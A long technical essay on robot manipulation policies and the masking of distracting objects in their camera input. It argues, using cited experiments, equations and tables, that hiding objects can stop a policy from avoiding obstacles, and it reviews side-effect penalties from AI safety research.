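On the carrot task, by contrast, CGVD did slightly worse than the policy running on ordinary images. Its developers attribute this to the inpainting, because removing clutter that doesn't resemble the target prevents little confusion, while the artefacts still hurt performance. BYOVLA's probe was meant to detect this situation. With such a probe, CGVD could have left the harmless objects alone, although the probe would have added more computing time at the start.

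### What "collision-aware" placement means

CGVD's method for arranging distractors is "collision aware" in the sense that it keeps objects from overlapping when the simulator places them before an episode. The simulator must fit 18 objects on a small table, and two solid objects in the same space would fly apart as soon as the simulation began. The term does not refer to any test of whether the arm hit objects during the episode, and the 77.5 percent is an ordinary success rate.

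Benchmarks that do study obstacles use similar spacing rules. Li and colleagues keep objects at least 5 centimetres apart to prevent overlap, but they also place them in the swept volume of a successful demonstration and make 70 percent of them tall, such as bottles and trophies. Placing objects in that volume forces the robot to avoid them. With spacing alone, a glass would end up between the spoon and the towel only by chance.

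### Misled by an object, or steering around it

The sensitivity probe measures how much an object changes the movement, not whether the change was a mistake. In the earlier example, the arm moved 6 millimetres to the left because the fork attracted it. Suppose the fork were replaced with a glass directly in front of the gripper, and the policy had learned to go around such objects. The arm could again move 8 millimetres forward and 6 to the left with the glass visible, and 10 millimetres straight ahead with it blurred. The score would be 6.3 millimetres in both cases, so BYOVLA would erase the glass as readily as the fork, provided GPT-4o listed both as irrelevant.

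This makes the error worse than a random one. A glass that the policy avoids gets a high score and is removed from the image, while a glass that the policy ignores gets a low score and stays, even though keeping it doesn't help. The probe will therefore flag obstacles more often when the policy is better at avoiding them.

Hancock and colleagues exclude this case from their tests by choosing distractors that "do not affect the trajectory required by the robot to reach the goal state". The correct movement is then the same with or without the object, so any large reaction is a fault. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), which uses changes in predicted action to choose new training data, counts a visual change as task-preserving only if an expert's action would stay the same. It treats a large shift in the policy's action as harmful sensitivity only under that condition. Even then, the size of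 the shift doesn't measure the size of the error, since both predictions could be wrong.

BYOVLA does not check the condition while the robot is running. The size of the visual change would not help either, because a large distractor may leave the right action unchanged while a small obstacle in the path requires a different one, as Qi and Yang (2026) point out in *RoboMP-DINOv2*. Newer probes have the same problem. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) blurs random parts of the image 100 times per step and records how far the actions of π0.5, a successor to π0, move each time. This shows in finer detail what the policy responds to, but it still doesn't separate good reactions from bad ones.

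Whether the glass is removed also depends on when BYOVLA probes the policy. In the spoon task, the arm first travels to the spoon, and the glass becomes important only when the arm turns towards the towel. BYOVLA normally probes only the opening image. Blurring the glass at that point would probably change little, so the glass would stay visible for the whole trial. Probing at every step would be more dangerous, because the glass's score would rise just as the arm began to swerve around it, and BYOVLA could then remove the glass. Hancock and colleagues found no benefit from probing at every step in their static scenes, but they expect it to help when people or objects are moving, which is also when avoidance matters most.

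A defender of BYOVLA can reply that today's policies rarely steer around anything, so the probe seldom has a good reaction to misjudge. *Distracted Robot* provides some support for this. Rasouli and colleagues ran π0 and other VLAs in SIMPLER, a simulator that includes the same spoon and carrot tasks. π0 touched a distractor in 84 percent of the cluttered scenes. It completed the task in 47 percent, but in only 9.3 percent without touching anything. Octo made contact in 87 percent. The researchers concluded that the policies lack effective obstacle avoidance. The contact figures include even light brushes, though, and a policy that often hits things may still avoid some of them. The argument also holds only as long as policies remain bad at avoidance.

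### What the prompts ask for

GPT-4o selects the candidates for removal before the probe runs. An object it labels relevant is not removed, whatever its score, so a better list could protect the glass.

The prompt makes it unlikely that the model will treat an object as relevant because the arm might hit it. The model has to list the objects "not relevant for completing the task", and a robot can complete the spoon task while knocking over the glass. In the worked example for "pick up the tomato", the answer lists pizza, olive oil and a lid as irrelevant. None of them is needed for the task, but an arm reaching for the tomato could easily knock over a bottle of olive oil. Asking what the arm might hit could produce a different list from the same picture.

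*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses both sorts of prompt in the same system, which simplifies cluttered scenes with GPT-4o for several kinds of robot software. For a conventional planner, the prompt instructs GPT-4o to include clutter that obstructs the goal objects, and adds, "Do NOT omit objects between robot and goal." The planner still checks for collisions with the objects GPT-4o leaves out, but it can't move them.

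For a VLA on a real robot, the prompt is to list every visible movable object except the target and the robot. In uncertain cases, the model should mark the object for removal unless it appears in the task description. LENS then inpaints everything on the list. The planner's version of the prompt would keep the glass and the VLA's would delete it, although the glass is equally solid in both cases.

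The VLA prompt reduces confusion, as it was designed to. When Liao and colleagues added extra bowls to simulated tasks in which the robot had to find one particular bowl, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 85 to 50 percent, and LENS raised it to 69. On a real arm that had to put toy fruit in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 40 trials with ordinary images and 18 of 40 with LENS. The reported scores are success rates, so they don't measure whether the robot hit any bowls or toys along the way.

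The models also make plain mistakes. In the OpenVLA test, GPT-4o often failed to list the silver lids on the stove, which Hancock and colleagues think partly explains why BYOVLA didn't restore the full success rate. Even when the list is right, the segmentation model may miss some of the objects on it. Hancock and colleagues expect better vision-language models to reduce such errors. Those models would still be given a prompt about only the task, however.

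### Acting on an old picture

CGVD saves time by assuming that the background stays still. The CGVD paper acknowledges that the stored picture stops matching the real scene if a distractor moves. If the gripper pushes the fork halfway out of the erased area, the stored tabletop still covers the half inside that area, but the live camera shows the half outside it, so the policy could suddenly receive an image of half a fork.

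Updating the masks continuously would fix this, but the developers say it is currently too slow for real-time control. They defend the stored picture as a practical compromise, which is reasonable if nothing on the table moves. But hiding objects from the policy may make the robot more likely to bump into them, and in tests by Rasouli and colleagues, π0 touched something in most cluttered scenes even with every object in view. Not every touch moves an object far enough to matter, but with 18 distractors on the table, the robot has many chances to move one that far.

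BYOVLA is less exposed to this problem because its design allows the segmentation model to find the listed objects again in each new frame. The list itself stays fixed, however, so a cup put down halfway through the task remains visible. This is better than hiding the cup, as ARRO would, if it is an obstacle, but a distracting cup could still disturb the policy. Hancock and colleagues tested only static scenes and expect that changing ones will require running the whole procedure at every step.

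### Judging objects by the outcome

*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) avoids the probe's ambiguity by using whether the policy succeeded instead of how it moved, and it removes objects from the table instead of the image. The system gives a vision-language model pictures and results from a few earlier trials. The model identifies the combinations of objects with which the policy succeeded most often, picks the largest such combination present in the new scene, and marks everything else for removal. The robot then drops the marked objects in a bin before the policy starts.

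StageCraft's results support selective removal. In simulation, the researchers trained one policy on 50 demonstrations and another on 250, then put three distractors in the scene. StageCraft removed an average of 3.1 objects per episode for the weaker policy, whose success rate rose from 0 to 66 percent, and 1.1 for the stronger one, whose rate rose from 85 to 98 percent. Which objects need to be removed evidently depends on the policy, so a list based only on the instruction will often be too long. On a real arm, StageCraft raised the success rates of two VLAs by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks.

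When the researchers replaced the selection rule with an instruction to remove as few distractors as possible, and gave the model the same trials, it removed a cup that the task required in 12 of the 25 episodes they examined. The system also needs enough trials to learn from. After a single lucky success with two distractors, it inferred that the policy could handle both, although the policy succeeded only 21 percent of the time.

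Physical removal also protects a glass that masking would hide from the policy, because the arm can't knock over a glass that is already in the bin. But the preparation adds about 200 seconds, and the method doesn't work for objects the robot can't lift. *TAG* (Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the policy the original image and uses a second image, with objects erased, only as a contrast to steer the policy.

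StageCraft would probably leave a glass in place if the policy usually steered around it and finished the task, a case that BYOVLA's probe could get wrong. But StageCraft would probably do the same if the policy usually knocked the glass over and still finished, because the earlier trials are labeled only by whether the task succeeded.

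## The objection that a policy cannot avoid what it cannot see

The better an edit makes a cluttered table look like a tidy one, the less the policy can tell the two apart. Critics object that the policy then can't steer around a glass that the edit has removed from its input.

The objection can be made exact with two scenes. In one, a glass stands a few centimetres to the left of the straight line from the spoon to the towel. In the other, it stands a few centimetres to the right, and everything else is the same. Call the scenes s and s′, and let M be the masking. If M(s) = M(s′), then

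π(a | M(s)) = π(a | M(s′)) for every movement a.

This holds for any policy, however large or well trained, because a function gives the same output for the same input. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the same condition in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* to define what an agent with a restricted view can do. If the robot makes the same movement in both scenes, the next masked images also match, and this continues until the arm touches something.

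Suppose the robot must pass on the left or the right, and the glass blocks one side. A policy that goes left with probability p, wherever the glass is, passes safely with probability 1 − p when the glass is on the left and p when it is on the right. If the two scenes are equally common, the average is (1 − p + p) / 2 = 1/2, whatever p is. A policy that sees the glass can pass safely every time.

A masked policy can't choose its route according to where the glass stands, but it doesn't follow that the robot will hit the glass. If some route is clear in both scenes, such as one high above the table, the policy can always take it.

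Imitation learning may not find such a route, because the demonstrators could see the glass and did not need to take that route. Weihs and colleagues prove that a student who imitates a better-informed teacher learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities over the situations that look alike to the student. If the demonstrators swerved left in half the scenes and right in the other half, the masked policy will swerve each way half the time, wherever the glass is.

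In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a few squares ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student learns to step left or right at random until it gets near an end. It could have done better with the same limited view by walking to one end and turning back if the goal wasn't there. The student doesn't move at random when the teacher takes a consistent detour. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a robot that can't observe the obstacle its demonstrator walked around will copy the detour even when there is no obstacle.

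This averaging affects systems such as ARRO, which also mask the training images. BYOVLA and CGVD edit images only while the robot is working, so their policies may have learned during training to go around a glass. With such a policy, deleting the glass from the image makes the robot move as if the table were clear.

### How the glass can still affect the policy

The argument holds only if the policy receives the same input in both scenes. The basic setup in *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* nearly meets this condition, because the policy's only inputs are recent frames from one external camera, and ARRO masks them all. Other robots have more ways to detect the glass.

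An unmasked wrist camera is the most obvious other way for the policy to detect a masked object. A force sensor can also detect a masked wine glass, but only after contact. That may be soon enough to stop the arm from pushing over a heavy plant pot, but it is probably too late for the glass.

The edited image may also contain traces of the glass. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a study of software that removes objects from video, finds that most methods repair only the area inside the object's outline, although shadows and reflections can extend far beyond it. BYOVLA's inpainting covers only the object's segment, so a deleted glass could leave its shadow on the table. Full masking removes the table and any shadow on it, but a glass in front of the spoon would still leave a gap in the spoon's outline. A policy can use these clues only if its training connected them with obstacles, and demonstrations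 on a bare table don't teach that connection.

Mistakes in the mask can also reveal the glass, but they are unreliable and can just as easily hide something the policy needs. *HSC-VLA* (2026) tested masks on a robot that had to collect several bowls. With a mask fixed at the start, the robot succeeded in 10 percent of trials, because the mask became outdated as objects moved and could cover areas that had become relevant. Updating the mask after each interaction raised success to 72 percent.

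Memory can also help if the robot has had an unedited view at some point. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that pushes objects apart to reach a target while its own arm blocks the camera. Different arrangements can look the same to this robot but require different pushes. The paper's system, TRACE, captures one clear view before the arm moves, simulates the whole task, and gives the policy the resulting plan along with a memory of past observations. It succeeded in 90.7 percent of 511 simulated scenes, compared with 43.4 percent when the robot only replayed the plan.

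TRACE also gives its policy data on which objects are out of sight and how long ago the camera last detected them. A masked policy usually lacks this information. It never sees the objects before they are masked, and an inpainted patch of table looks like a real one.

### What counts as irrelevant

Defenders of masking can reply that it removes only irrelevant things. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) gives "irrelevant" a precise meaning. Its system uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A small additional network, the Masker, dims parts of the image before the policy receives it.

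Let π* be an optimal policy and Q*(s, a) the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A pixel is a distraction in state s if π*(a | s) and Q*(s, a) do not depend on the pixel's value. Masking such a pixel is safe by definition, because the optimal behaviour does not depend on it. *DeGuV* (2025), a later masking method, also treats distractions as pixels that leave Q* unchanged.

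If the reward falls when the glass breaks, the glass should stay visible under this definition, because its position affects how much reward each movement will bring. Training also pushes the Masker to leave it visible. Grooten and colleagues train the Masker to reduce the error of the network that estimates Q*, and hiding something that matters for the reward increases this error.

However, the definition is incomplete because it considers changes to only one pixel at a time. A glass covers hundreds of pixels. If one of them changes, the others still show where the glass is, and the best action stays the same. Each pixel can therefore count as a distraction even though the glass as a whole does not. A sound test would move or remove the entire object and check whether the best action and its value stay the same.

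ARRO, BYOVLA and LENS don't apply this kind of test, and they keep roughly what the instruction names. The two meanings of "irrelevant" coincided in BYOVLA's experiments because Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that left the required path unchanged. The two meanings differ when a glass in the way changes the best path but not the instruction.

*RE4* (2026) removes the target and the robot from a depth image and treats whatever is left as something the robot must not hit, which covers obstacles that a list based on the instruction misses. On its own, this rule is too strict because it also covers places where the gripper has to go. All 200 of the paper's demonstrations ended with the gripper inside a bin, so the rule flagged every one as a collision. *RE4* therefore also subtracts a scan of the permanent workspace.

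Even a perfect test of relevance won't protect the glass if the reward ignores breakage. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) sort information by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird. The bird doesn't affect the sunlight, so they conclude that an agent can safely discard information about the bird, meaning that doing so won't reduce the reward. The glass is in the same position as the bird if the robot earns reward only for putting the spoon on the towel.

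Wang and colleagues add the condition that the discarded thing must affect only itself. A light glass that topples without slowing the arm meets it. A heavy jar that stops the arm or knocks the spoon out of the gripper doesn't, because the jar affects whether the robot completes the task.

In a small experiment in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026), a network learned to make the same selection. Each feature was a patch in a tiny synthetic image. When training included reward, the network's representation kept the features that affected the reward, and a simple classifier could read them with 100 percent accuracy. For a feature that the agent controlled but that earned no reward, accuracy was about 51 percent, where guessing gives 50. A network can thus learn to leave the glass out of its representation without anyone drawing a mask, though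 these images were far simpler than a kitchen.

### How often a straight path meets an object

A rough calculation shows how risky a fixed path is on a crowded table. Suppose the table measures 100 by 60 centimetres and the gripper carries the spoon 40 centimetres in a straight line, low over the surface. Suppose also that the effective half-width, which is half the width of the gripper and its load plus the radius of an object, is 10 centimetres. The gripper or its load then hits any tall object whose centre is within 10 centimetres of the line.

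The dangerous strip covers 40 × 20 = 800 square centimetres of a 6,000 square centimetre table. An object placed at random therefore has a probability of 800 / 6,000, or about 13 percent, of being hit. For n objects placed independently, the probability of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 800/6,000)ⁿ.

| Tall objects on the table | Probability of at least one hit | Average number hit |
|---|---|---|
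| 1 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.67 |
| 15 | 88% | 2.0 |

The calculation assumes that an object is equally likely to be at any spot on the table and that the objects' positions are independent. Real objects can't overlap, and people tend to leave the middle of a work surface clear or push things together against a wall. The strip also excludes the space around its two ends, where the gripper picks up and puts down the spoon. It doesn't include the forearm behind the gripper either, which could hit more objects. These figures illustrate the geometry and don't predict what any particular robot will do.

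Lifting the arm helps even if the policy cannot see the obstacles. If the gripper carries the spoon above the height of a stapler, it will pass over staplers without hitting them. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, 30 percent of the obstacles are short. With that mix, passing over only the short ones reduces the probability of a hit from 51 to 39 percent with five objects and from 88 to 77 percent with 15.

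If the arm also lifted the spoon above the bottles, it would risk hitting only the objects beside the spoon and the towel, where the gripper has to come down. This is the best answer to the objection for a masked policy, as long as the arm can reach that high and no shelf is in the way. The policy still has to learn the high route, and demonstrations on an empty table do little to teach it.

### Seeing the glass and having a reason to avoid it

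A policy that sees the unselected objects but ignores them is as likely to hit them as a policy that cannot see them. Masking removes the information needed to avoid objects, but training must also teach a policy to use that information. Reinforcement learning can do this with a penalty for collisions, and imitation learning can do it with demonstrations in which people steer around objects.

| | Collisions penalised, or avoidance demonstrated | No penalty and no avoidance demonstrated |
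|---|---|---|
| Object visible | The policy can learn to go around the object wherever it stands | The policy has the information but no reason to use it |
| Object masked | The policy can learn only a route that works on average | The policy has neither the information nor the reason |

Masking does the most harm in the left column, where it can replace real avoidance with a fixed route, but it may remove nothing useful in the right column. Making objects visible does not by itself guarantee fewer collisions. *MOSAIC* (2026) gave a VLA outlines and depth for the objects in its scene, and the policy completed more tasks but also became more exposed to collisions because it attempted more.

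The lower left entry needs some explanation, because a blind policy can still benefit from a penalty. Let c(τ, g) be the cost of taking route τ when the glass is at position g, including the length of the route and the penalty for a collision. A policy that sees the glass can choose the cheapest route for each g. A blind policy has to choose one way of acting for all of them, and the best it can do on average is

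min over τ of E[c(τ, g)],

which is never less than E[min over τ of c(τ, g)], the average cost with sight. If the glass stands on the left in 70 percent of scenes and on the right in 30, the blind policy should always go right. It then hits the glass in 30 percent of scenes. A larger penalty can't reduce that figure unless some other route, such as the high one, is available.

The two averages are equal when the glass is always in the same place. A masked robot can then avoid it perfectly from habit.

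### A robot that learned to avoid invisible pillars

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach a goal past two pillars that it couldn't see. The policy received nine numbers, giving the position and velocity of its gripper and the position of the goal. The pillars blocked the straight line to every goal and stood in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 millimetres.

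The reward included a small penalty for every step and a further penalty of 0.2 for each step spent inside a pillar. The simulated gripper could pass through the pillars, so a robot could collide and still reach the goal. One version of the reward added a proximity penalty, which began 80 millimetres from a pillar's surface and grew as the gripper got closer. Hao trained the policies with pillars that had a 30-millimetre radius, then tested them on thicker ones. Safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar.

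| Reward | Closest approach in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

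In the bottom row, a policy that saw no pillars avoided them in almost every trial because it had memorised where they stood. The result doesn't refute the objection, since the policy had learned one wide route in advance and couldn't adjust it. With the proximity penalty, the gripper at its closest point was on average about 78 millimetres from a pillar's centre, whatever the pillar's radius, so the gap to the pillar's surface shrank from 47.9 to 22.9 millimetres as the pillars grew.

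Hao acknowledges that the results don't cover layouts that change between episodes, where a policy that can't observe the obstacles "has no basis for avoidance." A fixed margin was enough to handle the 15-millimetre drift, but it would not be enough for a glass that someone puts down in a different place each day.

The collision penalty didn't produce that margin on its own. It is the same at 1 millimetre from the pillar as at 50, so the per-step penalty favours the shortest route, which passes very close to the pillar. Making the collision penalty 25 or 50 times larger helped only slightly or inconsistently. The wider route taken with the proximity penalty was about 19 percent longer.

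To test the top row of the two-by-two table, Hao retrained the policies with the pillars' relative positions and the distance to their surfaces added to the input. Under the weak collision penalty, observing the pillars made no statistically significant difference. With 40-millimetre pillars, the policy that could observe them collided in 58.2 percent of trials and the blind policy in 66.7 percent. With 55-millimetre pillars, the rates were 83.1 and 90.4 percent. Hao suggests that the penalty was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but didn't test this explanation. When the proximity penalty was added, the policy that could observe the pillars collided in at most 1.2 percent of trials, even at 55 millimetres, compared with 5.3 percent for the blind policy.

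A conventional planner built to use the pillars' positions and radius never collided with them and kept about 49 millimetres away at every radius. Its safe success rate was 90 percent, because it failed to reach some goals even when it ignored the pillars. Its paths were more than twice as long as the blind policy's.

None of the learned policies went over the pillars, although the pillars were only 21 centimetres tall and had open space above them. For most goals, the low route earned more reward. A blind robot may therefore be able to lift its arm over obstacles but never learn to do so in training.

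Every reward in the study penalised collisions, so the study provides no evidence about the right column of the two-by-two table. It also used coordinates instead of images and counted only contact by the gripper. Still, it is a practical guide to where masking does little harm. A policy can store a safe route in its weights when the fixtures never move, as in a factory cell, but not on a kitchen table, where the layout keeps changing.

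### Penalising damage that the mask hides

Research on AI safety has discussed the missing penalty for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so doing so is worthwhile if it saves even a little time.

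Designers could add a penalty for the vase, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes the usual form. If s is the current state and s′ a baseline, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing, the robot maximises

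task reward − β · d(s, s′),

where d measures how far the two states differ and β sets how much this matters. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

This penalty doesn't protect the vase if the software computes it from the masked image. The software then measures the distance d(M(s), M(s′)). Suppose s and s′ differ only in whether the vase is broken. The mask covers the vase in both, so M(s) = M(s′) and the distance is zero. If breaking the vase saves time worth one point, and the full penalty would have been ten, the robot gains a point instead of losing nine. Raising β doesn't help, because β times zero is zero. The argument about the two glasses also applies to the penalty calculation.

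If a mask stays in one place, the penalty might apply to a vase that has rolled out from under it, but only after the vase has fallen.

Amodei and colleagues warn that penalties for side effects can depend heavily on how the software represents the state. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out that an agent's representation may contain only the features relevant to its task, as it does with masking. They note that penalties based on deviation from a baseline, or on the ability to do future tasks, require a representation good enough to measure the change. As one alternative, they describe having a person rearrange the surroundings so that an unaware robot can do less harm, which here would mean moving the vase.

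Engineers who train in simulation can avoid the problem with the penalty, because the simulator tracks every object. They can compute d from the complete scene while the policy receives only masked images. The penalty then applies to every vase the robot breaks during training, but the policy still cannot see the vase. If the vase moves between episodes, the policy can learn to lift the arm or take a wider route, but not to go left when the vase is on the right.

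## The case for keeping unselected objects in the input

Masking removes the glass along with the fork. Some researchers would rather discard only the fork's misleading colours and textures, and keep the positions and outlines the policy needs to steer around the glass.

If software replaces the colour of every pixel in a scene with one of three labels (target, obstacle or background), a red glass and a green glass in the same spot produce the same input, so the colour can't affect the policy. Moving the glass from the left of the spoon's path to the right does change the input, because the patch of obstacle pixels moves. The policy can therefore learn a different route for each side, which it couldn't do if the glass were masked out.

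The fork also stays visible, as a fork-shaped patch marked as an obstacle. The patch no longer looks like a steel spoon, but it could still confuse a policy trained on bare tables, as a black patch can.

### Reaching through plants

Wang, Yao and Jawed (2026), in *ObstaDiff*, apply this idea to a robot arm that reaches past plants to touch a pepper. A camera on the wrist records colour and depth, and the system works in five steps:

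1. A detector, fine-tuned on about 80 annotated greenhouse images, finds the pepper and the obstacle plants. A segmentation model traces the plants' exact outlines.
2. Software turns the result into three masks, for target, obstacle and background, and stacks them with the depth image. The policy receives no colour.
3. An encoder, the part of the policy that condenses images into a short list of numbers, processes the masks and the depth image in separate small networks.
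4. A diffusion policy uses these numbers and the gripper's pose to predict the next 16 gripper poses. The robot carries out eight and predicts again.
5. Once the pepper's position in view matches the start of one of 26 recorded final movements, the robot replays that movement and touches the pepper.

The encoder's output consists mostly of positions. Each small network produces several feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever the network has found a particular pattern. For a feature map F, the encoder computes

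k = Σ softmax(F)(u, v) · (u, v),

where the sum runs over all grid positions (u, v). The softmax converts the map into weights that add up to 1, so k is a weighted average position. If F is high only along the edge of one stem, k is roughly where that edge lies in the image. The masks yield 32 such points and the depth image 16. With the seven numbers for the gripper's pose, that makes 103 numbers per moment, and the policy uses the last two moments.

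The researchers recorded 90 demonstrations of the approach, 30 in each of three arrangements of obstacle plants. People steered around the plants in these recordings, so the policy had examples of avoidance to imitate, unlike the π0 that Vo and colleagues trained on single grocery items. The final movement is replayed and doesn't adapt to obstacles, so the experiment tests only the approach.

Each method was then tested in 61 trials on the real arm. The pepper was in a new pose in 20, the plants were in new positions in 21, and the pepper was an unfamiliar green variety in 20. Success required touching the pepper "without safety violations". Trials with plant collisions probably counted as failures, since success and collision rates never add up to more than 100 percent. ACT in the table is another imitation-learning policy, built on a transformer. All methods used the same demonstrations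 and final movements.

| Policy | Input | Success | Collisions | Collisions with plants in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObstaDiff | labels and depth | 75.41% (46 of 61) | 8.20% (5 of 61) | 4 of 21 |
| Diffusion Policy | colour | 49.18% (30) | 26.23% (16) | 7 of 21 |
| Diffusion Policy | colour and depth | 50.82% (31) | 26.23% (16) | 7 of 21 |
| Diffusion Policy | labels and depth | 45.90% (28) | 27.87% (17) | 8 of 21 |
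| ACT | colour | 45.90% (28) | 14.75% (9) | 3 of 21 |
| ACT | labels and depth | 40.98% (25) | 11.48% (7) | 3 of 21 |

ObstaDiff had 16 more successes and 11 fewer collisions than the ordinary Diffusion Policy. The trials with a new pepper pose account for six of those 11, and the trials with rearranged plants, which test avoidance more directly, account for only three. Four of ObstaDiff's five collisions happened among rearranged plants. ACT collided slightly less often there, and its version with labels succeeded in 14 of the 21 trials, compared with 15 for ObstaDiff. ObstaDiff's clearest advantage over ACT is in overall success, because the difference between five collisions and nine could easily be chance.

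### The same labels with a standard encoder

The fourth row of the table matters most for the argument. Wang and colleagues gave Diffusion Policy the same input as ObstaDiff, but processed it with ResNet-18, Diffusion Policy's usual image network. They changed only the network's first layer, to accept four channels instead of three. The policy collided in 17 trials, one more than with plain colour images, and its success rate fell slightly. With the plants in new positions, it succeeded in 8 of 21 trials and collided in 8, the lowest success rate and the highest collision rate of all six methods.

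Labelling the obstacles didn't by itself make the policy avoid them. The policy hit the plants about as often as before, even though the input showed where they were and the demonstrations showed people going around them. Adding depth to the colour images made no difference to collisions either.

The researchers attribute the 29.5-percentage-point gap in success to the encoder, since the two policies shared everything else. They believe a standard image network ignores the different meanings of the four channels and has to relearn spatial relations that the masks already make explicit. A small encoder may also learn better from 90 demonstrations than a large one does. The study doesn't test the small encoder on ordinary colour and depth images, which would help to separate these explanations.

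No one removed the obstacle mask from ObstaDiff and measured collisions again. Even if someone did, the results would need careful interpretation because the plants would still appear in the depth image.

*MOSAIC* trained π0.5 to outline the target, the destination and the obstacles, and compared this with a version that left out the obstacle outlines. Half of the demonstrations took place in clutter. In cluttered simulated scenes, adding the obstacle outlines raised success from 52.7 to 55.4 percent but did not reduce collisions. The collision rate rose from 43.1 to 44.1 percent, and collision-free success rose only from 38.7 to 39.2 percent.

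The complete system also trains the policy's attention, the weight it gives each part of the image, to concentrate on obstacles near the arm. In the published examples, attention did move to the likely points of contact, but the complete system still collided in 44.8 percent of cluttered trials, compared with 39.7 percent for π0.5 without any of these additions. Collision-free success rose slightly overall, from 39.7 to 41.3 percent, but fell from 34.5 to 27.0 percent in the larger of two kitchens.

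### How far one greenhouse can carry the claim

ObstaDiff's trials show that a policy with labelled obstacles can learn to approach a target with few collisions. The trials used one crop in one indoor testbed, and the test layouts were new arrangements of the same three species of obstacle plant used in training. Each method had only one trial per configuration, so the results show how performance varies across layouts but not how reliably the robot handles any one of them.

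Household clutter would be harder for the detector. ObstaDiff assigns every pixel that is neither target nor recognised obstacle to the background. The detector might miss a watering can left among the plants, and the policy would then receive it as background. The depth image would still contain the can's shape, but the ablation gives little reason to expect the policy to avoid the can from depth alone. The subtraction rule in *RE4* would count the can as an obstacle.

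The experiment also didn't test a masked policy. Its results support labelling obstacles over using ordinary images, but they can't show how many collisions masking would have caused in the same greenhouse.

### Marking the chosen objects without deleting the rest

Qi and Yang compare the two approaches directly, in simulation. Their encoder receives the full colour image and adds a marker wherever a chosen object appears. An image network called DINOv2 first divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid and describes each square with a list of numbers. The encoder then computes

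S(u, v) = F(u, v) + P(u, v) + Σᵣ Mᵣ(u, v) · eᵣ.

F describes the square at (u, v), and P encodes its position. Mᵣ is 1 where chosen object r appears and 0 elsewhere, and eᵣ is a learned marker for that object. A glass that was not chosen gets no marker, but its square keeps F and P. Another network then relates all the squares to each other, so a marked can's path may depend on an unmarked obstacle.

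One task was to put away a can, either with a clear path or with an obstacle that could block the direct route. All methods trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task, in scenes without extra clutter. The table gives success rates with objects in new positions.

| What the policy received | Clear path | Obstacle | Obstacle and clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen objects and the arm, as 3D points | 84% | 7% | 3% |
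| Only the chosen objects and the arm, as an image | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Full image | 82% | 75% | 52% |
| Full image with masks as extra channels | 82% | 77% | 3% |
| Full image with markers | 86% | 83% | 80% |

The first row is the best experimental support so far for the objection to masking. The policy with masked 3D points did as well as the others when the path was clear, but almost always failed when an obstacle was present. The second row is less useful because the policy with masked images did badly even on a clear path.

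Keeping an obstacle in the image lets a policy avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it will, as the fourth row shows. This policy, adapted from a system called RoboGround, received the whole image and had a 77 percent success rate with the obstacle when there was no clutter. Adding irrelevant objects reduced that to 3 percent, though the obstacle was as visible as before. On the clear path, clutter lowered its success only to 60 percent. The policy lost its ability to avoid the obstacle once the scene became unfamiliar.

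Masking did better in a task that only required placing a cube, where the surroundings didn't matter. The policy with masked 3D points succeeded in 78 percent of cluttered trials, compared with 56 percent for the policy with markers. Qi and Yang don't report collision counts for any task, so the failures in the obstacle task could include stalled or misdirected movements as well as crashes.

Another of their experiments shows how discarding colour can hurt performance. The robot had to take a pot off the stove when a light on the stove was green and put butter in the pot when the light was red. The researchers made their policy less dependent on object colours by recolouring only the chosen objects in the training images. This policy succeeded in 88 percent of green-light trials and 71 percent of red-light trials, compared with 25 and 19 percent for a policy trained with colour changes across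 the entire image. ObstaDiff's three labels would hide the light's colour. They would also give a wine glass and a plastic cup of the same shape the same label, although the robot should keep farther away from the glass.

### Training attention instead of editing images

Attention can also be shaped during training alone, so that the robot needs no detector while it works. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFocus-IL*, have a vision-language model mark the important objects in the demonstrations. Software places a soft bright spot on each one, producing a map g that is close to 1 at the important objects and close to 0 far from them. Earlier positions remain as fainter, wider spots, which helps when the detector misses an object for a moment. The policy then minimises

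L = L_BC + λ · ‖(1 − g) · ψ(o)²‖,

where L_BC is the usual behaviour-cloning error, ψ(o) is the network's internal response at each point of the image o, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Responding to anything outside the bright spots increases the loss.

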